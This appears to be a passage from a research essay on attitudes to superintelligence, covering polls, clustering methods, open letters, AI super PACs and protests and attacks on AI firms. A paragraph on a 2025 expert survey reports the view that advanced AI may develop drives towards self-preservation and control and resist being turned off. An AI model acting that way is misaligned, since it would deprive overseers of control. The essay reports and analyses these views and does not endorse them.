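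Many people also accept arguments from both sides. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67% thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superintelligence, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33% accepted both reasons. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same pattern for AI in science and technology, where 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", none of which implies support for a ban.

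A person can fear for human survival without being a Terran. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone with the second worry might want their own country to build superintelligence before an enemy does.

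### Asking about building and becoming together

Surveys on human enhancement usually leave out superintelligence. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 American adults about three ways of enhancing people. Of these adults, 56% thought computer chips in the brain to improve thinking were a bad idea for society, 13% thought they were a good idea, and 31% weren't sure. Thirty percent thought editing babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease was a good idea, and 30% thought it was a bad one. So people's views depended heavily on the technology, and a single question about "enhancement" would have missed this. The survey also asked about AI, but only about applications such as driverless cars and facial recognition.

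The Sentience Institute asked 1,099 American adults about both subjects between May and July 2023, in a supplement to its AIMS survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

These totals don't reveal how many people gave each combination of answers, but they do set limits. At least 35% must have supported both bans, since 64 + 71 − 100 = 35, and no more than 64% can have done so. The other limits follow by subtraction. Treating people who don't support a ban as willing to allow the technology gives these possible shares for the four combinations of building and becoming:

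| | Would allow enhanced humans | Would ban enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow the data centres | Build and become: 0–29% | Build only: 7–36% |
| Would ban the data centres | Become only: 0–29% | Refuse both: 35–64% |

"Refuse both" could be the largest type by far. The table also suggests that at least 7% of people hold the "build only" position, which has hardly any well-known advocates. These figures are approximate because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that question, and because people who don't support a ban on something don't necessarily want it built. The institute could calculate exact figures from its existing data by counting how many people gave each combination of answers.

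Pauketat and colleagues averaged support for bans on enhanced humans, robot-human hybrids and sentient AI into a single "AI caution" index. This suits their purpose of studying caution in general, but it gives a middling score both to someone who is lukewarm about every ban and to someone who strongly supports one and strongly opposes another. A typology that separates attitudes toward building superhuman intelligence from attitudes toward becoming superhuman needs to distinguish these two people.

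It is also somewhat unclear what respondents had in mind, because the researchers didn't define "AI-enhanced humans", a term that could cover anyone from a person with a smart hearing aid to someone whose body is mostly machine. The response was much warmer when Bryson Gillette described enhancement as a benefit, with 53% saying that "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" was a good reason to develop superintelligence. This difference seems more likely to come from the wording than from Americans becoming more favourable between 2023 and 2025, since "expanding capabilities" sounds nicer than "robot-human hybrid".

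### How an algorithm finds groups

To find out whether people fall into types, researchers can ask them many questions and use a computer to look for groups in the answers. The simplest common method is k-means clustering, which could be applied, for example, to a survey that scores each person from 0 (never build superintelligence) to 10 (build it immediately).

1. The researcher chooses a number of groups, for example two.
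2. The computer places two centres on the scale, often at random.
3. It assigns each person to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the average score of the people assigned to it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nobody changes group.

With ten questions, each person is a point in ten-dimensional space instead of a point on a line, but the steps are the same.

This procedure returns two groups whether or not two groups exist. If opinion is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the centres end up at 2.5 and 7.5, with a boundary at 5. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so it falls from 8.3 for the whole population to 2.1 within each group. The researcher could then report that two types account for 75% of the variation in opinion, even though people at 4.9 and 5.1 hold almost the same opinion and would be in opposite groups. With a bell-shaped spread, where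 most people are in the middle, the two types would account for about 64%.

Latent class analysis is more careful. It assumes that the population contains a number of hidden classes and that each class has its own probability of saying yes to each question. Within a class, the answers are supposed to be independent of one another. The probability of a particular set of answers is then

P(answers) = Σ_c π_c × Π_j P(answer to question j | class c)

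where π_c is the share of people in class c. The computer starts with guesses for the class sizes and the probabilities, works out how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, and uses the results to improve its guesses. It repeats this until they stop changing.

Researchers choose the number of classes by balancing fit against complexity. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

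BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. With ten yes-or-no questions, an extra class adds 11 quantities, one for its size and ten for its answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, this raises the second term by 11 × ln 1,000, or about 76, so the extra class improves the score only if it lowers the first term by more than that.

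This guards against dividing people because of random noise, but not against dividing a smooth spread of attitudes. Suppose everyone lies on a continuous scale from caution to enthusiasm, and the computer cuts it into two classes. Within the enthusiastic class, the most enthusiastic people will still say yes to more questions than those near the boundary. Answers within the class are therefore correlated, which violates the model's assumption that they are independent, so adding a third class improves the fit. In a large survey, this may continue up to four or five classes, each with a plausible profile that someone can give a vivid name.

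A researcher who wants to know whether the classes are real should therefore check whether a continuous scale fits the same answers just as well. The researcher should also count the people in the middle. In the earlier example of two equal groups whose members each gave their own group's typical answer 90% of the time, fewer than two people in 1,000 would give five answers typical of each side. A smooth spread of opinion would normally put many more people in the middle. The analysis should also be repeated on a second sample, because accidental groups often change or disappear.

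The public surveys described above don't provide this evidence. Bryson Gillette profiled three groups, the "bought in", the "ambiguous" and the "not bought in", but sorted people into them by their answers to one question. This is a good way to describe opinion, but it can't establish that the groups are distinct, just as dividing adults at 180 centimetres doesn't show that tall people are a separate kind.

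Pauketat and colleagues found two clusters of attitudes. Fear of extinction, support for bans and a sense of being threatened by AI tended to go together, as did trust in AI, positive feelings about it and concern for its welfare. People who scored high on one cluster tended to score low on the other, so a scale from wary to warm is a reasonable summary. But these correlations don't show that people divide into a wary group and a warm group with few in between, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't show that there are two kinds of body.

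### Experts

The best-known claim that two groups exist is about AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements. The survey was about artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

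Field identified two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They usually want general AI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and put more weight on safety research. Experts who wanted general AI "soon" gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

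The outlooks again come from correlations between beliefs, and some of the correlations may be quite weak. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of the experts must also have mixed the outlooks, because 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks (a "tool" belief) and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks (an "agent" belief).

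The way Field recruited respondents may have sharpened the contrast. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. They disagreed much more strongly than the other respondents with the claims that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Given Field's averages, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two beliefs, even if they were unrelated within each group. The 10% response rate adds uncertainty, as Field acknowledges, because experts who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply.

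*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, describes Field's result as two "polarized camps". That description goes well beyond the data. Field didn't ask the experts whether they identified with a side or worked with others who shared their views, and the results don't show that few of them were in the middle. The more cautious description, that the experts' beliefs tend to cluster into two sets, is well supported.

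Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their worry could have led to their familiarity with it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Opinions barely changed, which Field sees as a sign of robust worldviews. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could not have detected anything but a large effect.

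A longer experiment casts more doubt on the idea that unfamiliarity explains the disagreement. For its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debate for eight weeks. At the end, the typical concerned participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%.

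The two groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at all cognitive tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the probability of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong. A typology based on p(doom) alone would exaggerate how different the groups are, since they were 200 times apart on one question and nearly agreed on a closely related one. The institute picked people for holding opposing views, so the results don't show how the wider population of experts divides.

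### From opinion to action

People can give a pollster an opinion on a subject they rarely think about. Only about half of the Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll had thought regularly about AI's long-term effects. Among those who did not support superintelligence, 27% had never used an AI tool. In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents were asked when the first artificial superintelligence would exist, without being given a definition, and 24% said it already did. Some of the people calling for bans may therefore have known little about what they wanted to ban.

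However, the apparent effect of expertise can depend on whether pollsters test people's knowledge or ask them to rate it themselves. In the same Bryson Gillette poll, 72% of those who knew most about what current AI can do were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than the public as a whole.

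Opinions are also still forming. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of people with no answer on whether AI will do more good or harm in education fell from 15% in April 2025 to 9% in March 2026, while the share answering "more harm" rose by ten points. Gallup (2026) reports that young adults are becoming more sceptical of AI, which is a problem for any typology that treats the young as natural enthusiasts. The Sentience Institute ran the AIMS survey again in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026). Surveys like this can track the overall balance of opinion, but only surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether individuals stay in the same type.

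In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger probably predicts political action better than a mild preference for slower development does. But the anger might be about jobs, schools or electricity bills, and being angry is very different from supporting violence, so researchers have to ask about violence separately.

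The polls also don't make people choose between priorities. A voter who opposes superintelligence may still vote for a candidate who supports it because they care more about rents or healthcare. If the 64% in the 2025 poll is right, about 170 million American adults don't want anyone to build superintelligence under present conditions. Even if all the signatures on the open letter against it came from Americans, fewer than one in 2,000 of those adults would have signed. Many of the others have probably never heard of the letter.

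## How people and organisations line up in public

People who sign a letter, sponsor a bill, pay for election advertising or resign leave a public record and can lose money, allies or a job, unlike people who answer an anonymous poll. These records reveal camps, and researchers can use them to examine whether someone's view of superintelligence helps predict what they do, or whether their party, employer and financial interests predict it just as well.

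### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised both of the best-known letters against building more powerful AI.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When the halt would end | After six months | When there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
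| Signatures | Over 1,100 at first, later more than 30,000 | 71,390 |
| Best-known signatories | Technologists and AI researchers | The same groups, plus politicians, broadcasters, artists, a papal adviser and royalty |

Fortune (2023) named Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, Elon Musk and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, among the early signatories of the first letter. Wozniak and Mostaque signed again in 2025, but the 2025 list is much broader. According to the Future of Life Institute, it includes the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. CyberScoop also lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Party affiliation would have been a poor predictor of these signatures. But campaigners like to recruit politically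 varied signatories, so we can't infer from the names how common the view is within either party.

None of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies signed in 2025, but researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did. Thousands of their colleagues didn't sign, so the researchers' own views probably explain why they did.

When signing is risky, a missing signature is very weak evidence of a person's views. Suppose that 30% of a company's researchers support a prohibition, that only one supporter in ten is willing to sign, and that no opponent signs. Then 27 of every 97 researchers who didn't sign are supporters, so learning that a researcher hasn't signed lowers the chance that they support a prohibition only from 30% to about 28%.

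Signatures are also a weak guide to motives. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of the pause letter's earliest signatories, found a wide range of reasons for signing and says that some signatories almost certainly did not firmly believe in an existential risk. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts critics' accusations that prominent signatories wanted to hold back their competitors, and the complaint that some of them ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. These criticisms gained some support when Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

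Some people take a public position by resigning, which can involve a large sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take that wealth away. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned a few weeks after Kokotajlo because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and then joined Anthropic. A resignation like Leike's is good evidence that someone objects to how their employer is building AI, but it is no evidence that they want everyone to stop.

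### What organisations told the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its plan for AI and published 10,068 of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the comments into six worldviews: accelerationists, responsible AI advocates, open AI innovators, safety advocates, supporters of public interest AI, and national security hawks. They read 45 submissions closely and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to give each comment a primary and a secondary worldview.

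A company's line of business predicted its public position fairly well. Older firms that sell technology to other businesses tended to be responsible AI advocates, while internet platforms, venture capital firms and the companies building the most advanced AI tended to be accelerationists. Hardly any company argued mainly for safety. Anthropic was the notable exception, although it is in the same business as OpenAI.

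The method may exaggerate how well employer predicts worldview. Carvão and colleagues asked the model to identify the submitter and choose the worldview in the same step, so the fact that a comment came from a venture capital firm, for example, could have influenced its label. In a trial, Gemini and a second model agreed on about 85% of the worldviews. If chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be 0.7, which is respectable, but it wouldn't rule out this bias because both models could have it.

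The researchers also discarded 485 comments that made no constructive suggestion, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". That was sensible for a study of policy proposals, but it removed some of the people most hostile to AI. Their "civil society" group combines private individuals, universities and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted only about 755 comments from organisations, so "civil society" in the full dataset is mostly individuals who chose to write in.

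Who people work for is related to how they argue as well as what they ask for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 potential American rules. After adjusting for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. These findings don't show who would build a superintelligence, because most of the comments were about ordinary regulation.

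### Divisions within the parties

Marc Andreessen and Steve Bannon both support Trump, but Andreessen wants AI to develop faster and Bannon has called for a prohibition. The division between technologists and populists on the right affected legislation in 2025, when Republican leaders tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a prominent populist Republican then in the House, voted for the bill but later said she would have opposed it if she had known about this provision. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

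The technologists lost that vote, but it isn't a reliable count of the senators who disagreed with them, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Trump kept pressing for national rules that would override "cumbersome" state laws, as Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

On the left, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal department for AI. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Bannon and Sanders both want a prohibition, but signing similar demands is much easier than voting for the same bill, especially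 one that creates a new government department.

In September 2026, the same month Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, companies that disagree about regulation signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Signing the accord doesn't distinguish the more cautious companies from the less cautious ones, because they all had a reason to sign. Voluntary commitments are less burdensome than a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

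Economic interest also united governments of different parties in Europe. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act, and proposed codes of conduct instead. A centrist president led France, a social democrat led Germany and a right-wing coalition governed Italy. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Those companies would have been a better predictor of the three governments' position than the governments' views on superintelligence. The final Act nonetheless contained binding rules for such models.

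### Rival election funds

The most expensive public contest over AI has been between two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Its largest donors include Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, has given millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

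Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats, so party doesn't predict which network supports a candidate. Line of business doesn't explain the division either, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products. Molly White, who tracks the spending, told WYSU (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. Competition could explain why they are on opposite sides, but not why Anthropic is the one asking for more rules. Its leaders may be more worried about AI, or they may think a reputation for safety is good for business. Both motives would lead to the same donations, so we can't infer the motive from the donations.

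Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, is a more informative case because rivalry between AI companies is a less obvious motive for him. He funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that mainly wants AI regulation. He also seems to be the "Chris Larson" whom Fortune listed among the signatories of the 2023 letter. If so, his signature predicted how he would spend his money three years later.

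The networks' biggest fight was over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, was running. Fortune (2026) put the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, though Sledge's total, based on campaign filings, is only $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted less regulation.

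The networks' other results are less impressive than they look because of the races they chose. According to a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, but many were probably going to win anyway. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to general-election races that were in doubt.

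White's early results, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), include nine competitive races that had both a result and some AI money:

| Race | Money from AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
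| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for the Republican from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for the Republican from Public First | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against the Republican from Public First; $977,000 for the Democrat from You Can Push Back | Democrat |
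| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican from Public First | Republican |

Some of this money went to primaries. Democrats won all eight races in which they faced a Republican, regardless of which AI group had spent money or which candidate it had supported. The ninth race was between a Republican and an independent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that year. Someone who knew only that the party was having a good year would have predicted these results. Anger about data centres may have contributed to that good year; in South Carolina, the Democrat had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

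Neither of the two big networks wants to ban superintelligence. Andreessen, Brockman and Amodei would all count as builders in a typology of building, becoming and refusing, so the most expensive fight in AI politics has been almost entirely among builders. Groups outside the industry have far less money. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had nearly $400,000 in the bank in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

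### Who would hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 some of the same companies' leaders began to argue about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against giving up human control. Neither named Anthropic, but Mills presented their remarks as aimed at what some people saw as Amodei's worldview.

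Mills had some evidence about Amodei himself. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. Mills also quoted him as saying there would be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

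Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He opposed letting AI govern, which he said was different from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without making different products. Axios told Newsweek it stood by its reporting (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

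The distinction between governing and doing a task is sound, and it accounts for the remark about life-critical cases if Amodei was thinking of tasks like driving. It accounts less well for the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But describing a possible economy isn't the same as recommending it, and Amodei had suggested that the AI systems might derive their judgements from human values.

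Both sides assigned each other to types, and each description was useful to a competitor. In Mills's account, critics thought Anthropic was willing to give up human agency, while Amodei portrayed his rivals as only pretending to disagree with him. Castro thought the executives might be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, another rival, agreed with Amodei. In Dan Faggella's matrix, the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Wang would probably put all three under "Progression", where AI serves human values, but a researcher who coded them from their rivals' descriptions would put Amodei in a different category.

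Dean Ball of OpenAI was more careful, telling Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover to machines but that "People don't always think it's good." He was distinguishing successionists, who want a handover, from people who only expect one. That difference is easily lost when one company describes another.

### Is this a cleavage?

A disagreement becomes a cleavage when it lasts and each side has its own social position, shared identity and organisations. Class in twentieth-century Europe is the standard example. Industrial workers lived differently from factory owners, thought of themselves as workers, and supported unions and labour parties for generations.

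Many organisations have taken sides in the dispute over superintelligence, but few voters think of themselves as accelerationists or as opponents of superintelligence. Even the people who signed the 2025 letter have little else in common. The sides don't differ clearly in social background either. People who work in technology are more favourable to superintelligence than most, but the researchers and executives on opposite sides have similar jobs, incomes and education, and often used to be colleagues. The division is also only a few years old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

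The dispute over superintelligence isn't yet a political cleavage, but whether it will keep cutting across older divisions is harder to say. Bannon and Rice signed the same letter, both super PAC networks fund candidates from both parties, and Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, has cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humans, not robots. But the only bill to ban superintelligence discussed here comes from two politicians on the left. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advert promoting AI and warning that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". If voters come to associate regulation with Sanders, many Republicans who now fear AI may change their minds or keep quiet.

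A vote in Congress on Casar's narrower ban would be a useful test of whether the issue divides the parties. If 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large other party voted for it, party would account for only 4% of the variation in votes, and the issue would still cut across party lines. If the figures were 95% and 5%, party would account for 81%, and knowing a legislator's view of superintelligence would add little to knowing their party.

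## The record of protests, threats and attacks

Opponents of AI have gone beyond signing letters and funding candidates. During 2026 they packed council meetings, occupied an office and broke windows. In April, gunfire hit a city councilman's house and a firebomb hit an AI chief executive's property. But most of the opposition was lawful and was about buildings.

### Local opposition to data centres

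The data centres where companies train and run AI need a lot of land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs, tracks opposition to them for clients who want to know how politically risky a site is. It counted 396 active opposition groups in the United States at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The 833 groups were in 49 states (Data Center Watch, 2026).

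These groups often get their way, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) gave totals for the projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the following winter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) has the figures for the spring:

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
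| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The decline in the spring may not mean that opposition was weakening, since opponents have no project to block if a developer never applies. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes state and local governments restricting data centres before anyone proposes one, and its links include a statewide moratorium in New York and a temporary pause in Cleveland.

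A Fortune article reported 25 outright cancellations in 2025 and a little over 20 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 projects in that quarter were probably only delayed. It also put the number of local opposition groups at 188, less than half the count for the end of 2025, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what counts as an active group. Data Center Watch sells its detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check it, and a firm that advises on political risk has some reason to count generously. Even so, legislators from both parties proposed moratoria in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, which is hard to explain if the opposition is mostly an artefact of counting.

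Fortune (2026) cited a report that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents can't be objecting to noise from an existing centre next door. Living near a data centre could still affect whether people oppose them. If 4% of all Americans lived near one, for example, opponents would be twice as likely as the average American to do so.

Few of the usual complaints about data centres are about superintelligence. People worry that a centre will raise their electricity bills, use up local water, make noise and bring hardly any jobs. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) cites a Gallup finding that about 79% of Americans think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people may well want both American leadership in AI and no data centre in their county.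 Developers would see these people as opponents, even though they would count as builders in a survey about superintelligence.

The pattern is similar abroad. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes Malaysia's first protest at a data-centre construction site, in February 2026, where residents cited health and the environment. In the Spanish region of Aragon, where several American companies have built data centres, people were angry mainly at elected officials. In these cases people were asking why their representatives hadn't listened to them, whereas de Garis expected the public to argue about which species should dominate the planet.

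### Occupations and street protests

Some protesters have broken the law without threatening anyone. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Police have also arrested scores of people who protested or defied the officials in charge at local meetings about data centres.

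Maari (2026), in *On vit dans une dystopie*, describes a protest in Montreal on 16 September 2026 that brought together people with different causes. They gathered outside ALL IN, a summit that drew more than 6,500 people from the technology industry. One speaker had come from Sherbrooke to oppose a very large data centre 600 metres from homes, and also objected to the use of such centres for surveillance and for choosing military targets. A member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, was glad that the public was starting to notice those risks. An environmental activist complained that nobody was listening to concerns about social problems or the climate. Some protesters wore masks, and some chanted calls to burn down data centres.

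The protest ended in clashes with the police. A photojournalist, William Wilson, told Maari that officers pepper-sprayed him, pushed him to the ground, kicked him and beat him with batons, although he had repeatedly identified himself as press. He spent about eight hours in hospital. If his account is right, the most serious violence described that day came from the police, and a list of only what opponents of AI did would omit it.

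### Threats and damage to property

The Soufan Center, a think tank that studies security and extremism, has monitored online comments about AI and data centres by hand and with automated tools. In November 2025 it reported that threats to sabotage data centres had proliferated over the previous year. Calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were common. By May 2026 it had found a "small but growing" number of violent comments. Sabotage remained the most frequent threat, but some of the most menacing language concerned local officials deciding whether to allow a data centre.

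Neither brief gives the number of threats or the number of comments examined, which makes the trend hard to interpret. If 1% of comments about AI are violent and the total number of comments triples, the number of violent comments also triples, even though the average commenter is no angrier. The briefs are better evidence of what people threaten and why than of how fast the danger is growing.

Actual damage has been modest. In San Francisco, activists stop driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and other people have vandalised the cars. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at the site of a planned Microsoft data centre.

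The most prominent attack on an AI laboratory came the night before the Montreal summit. About ten people damaged the offices of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and those of an AI company nearby. In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, Wilkins (2026) writes that the group "ransacked" both, but the police statement he quotes mentions only smashed windows and graffiti. One of the slogans was "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman they found nearby and released her without conditions.

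Ten people acting together at night must have planned the attack, but broken windows don't stop anyone from training an AI system. The vandals seem to have wanted to send a message just before a summit, whereas the saboteurs in de Garis's story are trying to stop the work.

During protests in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. This attack was much more destructive, but it is irrelevant here. The Soufan Center links the protests to inequality, corruption and unemployment, and notes that the building wasn't an AI data centre. A list of data-centre attacks that left out motives would still include the fire.

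### The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco

Early on 6 April 2026, 13 bullets hit the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, and woke him. The attacker left a note that read "no data centers". Gibson had supported a proposal to build one in a residential neighbourhood.

Four days later, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The most detailed account is *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the federal complaint against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, which rests on an FBI agent's sworn statement. It alleges that he threw a firebomb at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to a gate, and that at about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters with more incendiary materials and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported him saying that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.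 Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

Prosecutors say he travelled to California to kill Altman (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*, 2026). Their main evidence about motive is a three-part document that police found on him. According to Villalobos, the first part says he had killed or tried to kill Altman, encourages others to commit such crimes, and lists the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second is about "our impending extinction" and the danger that AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived.

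The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. California has charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges could bring a sentence of 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

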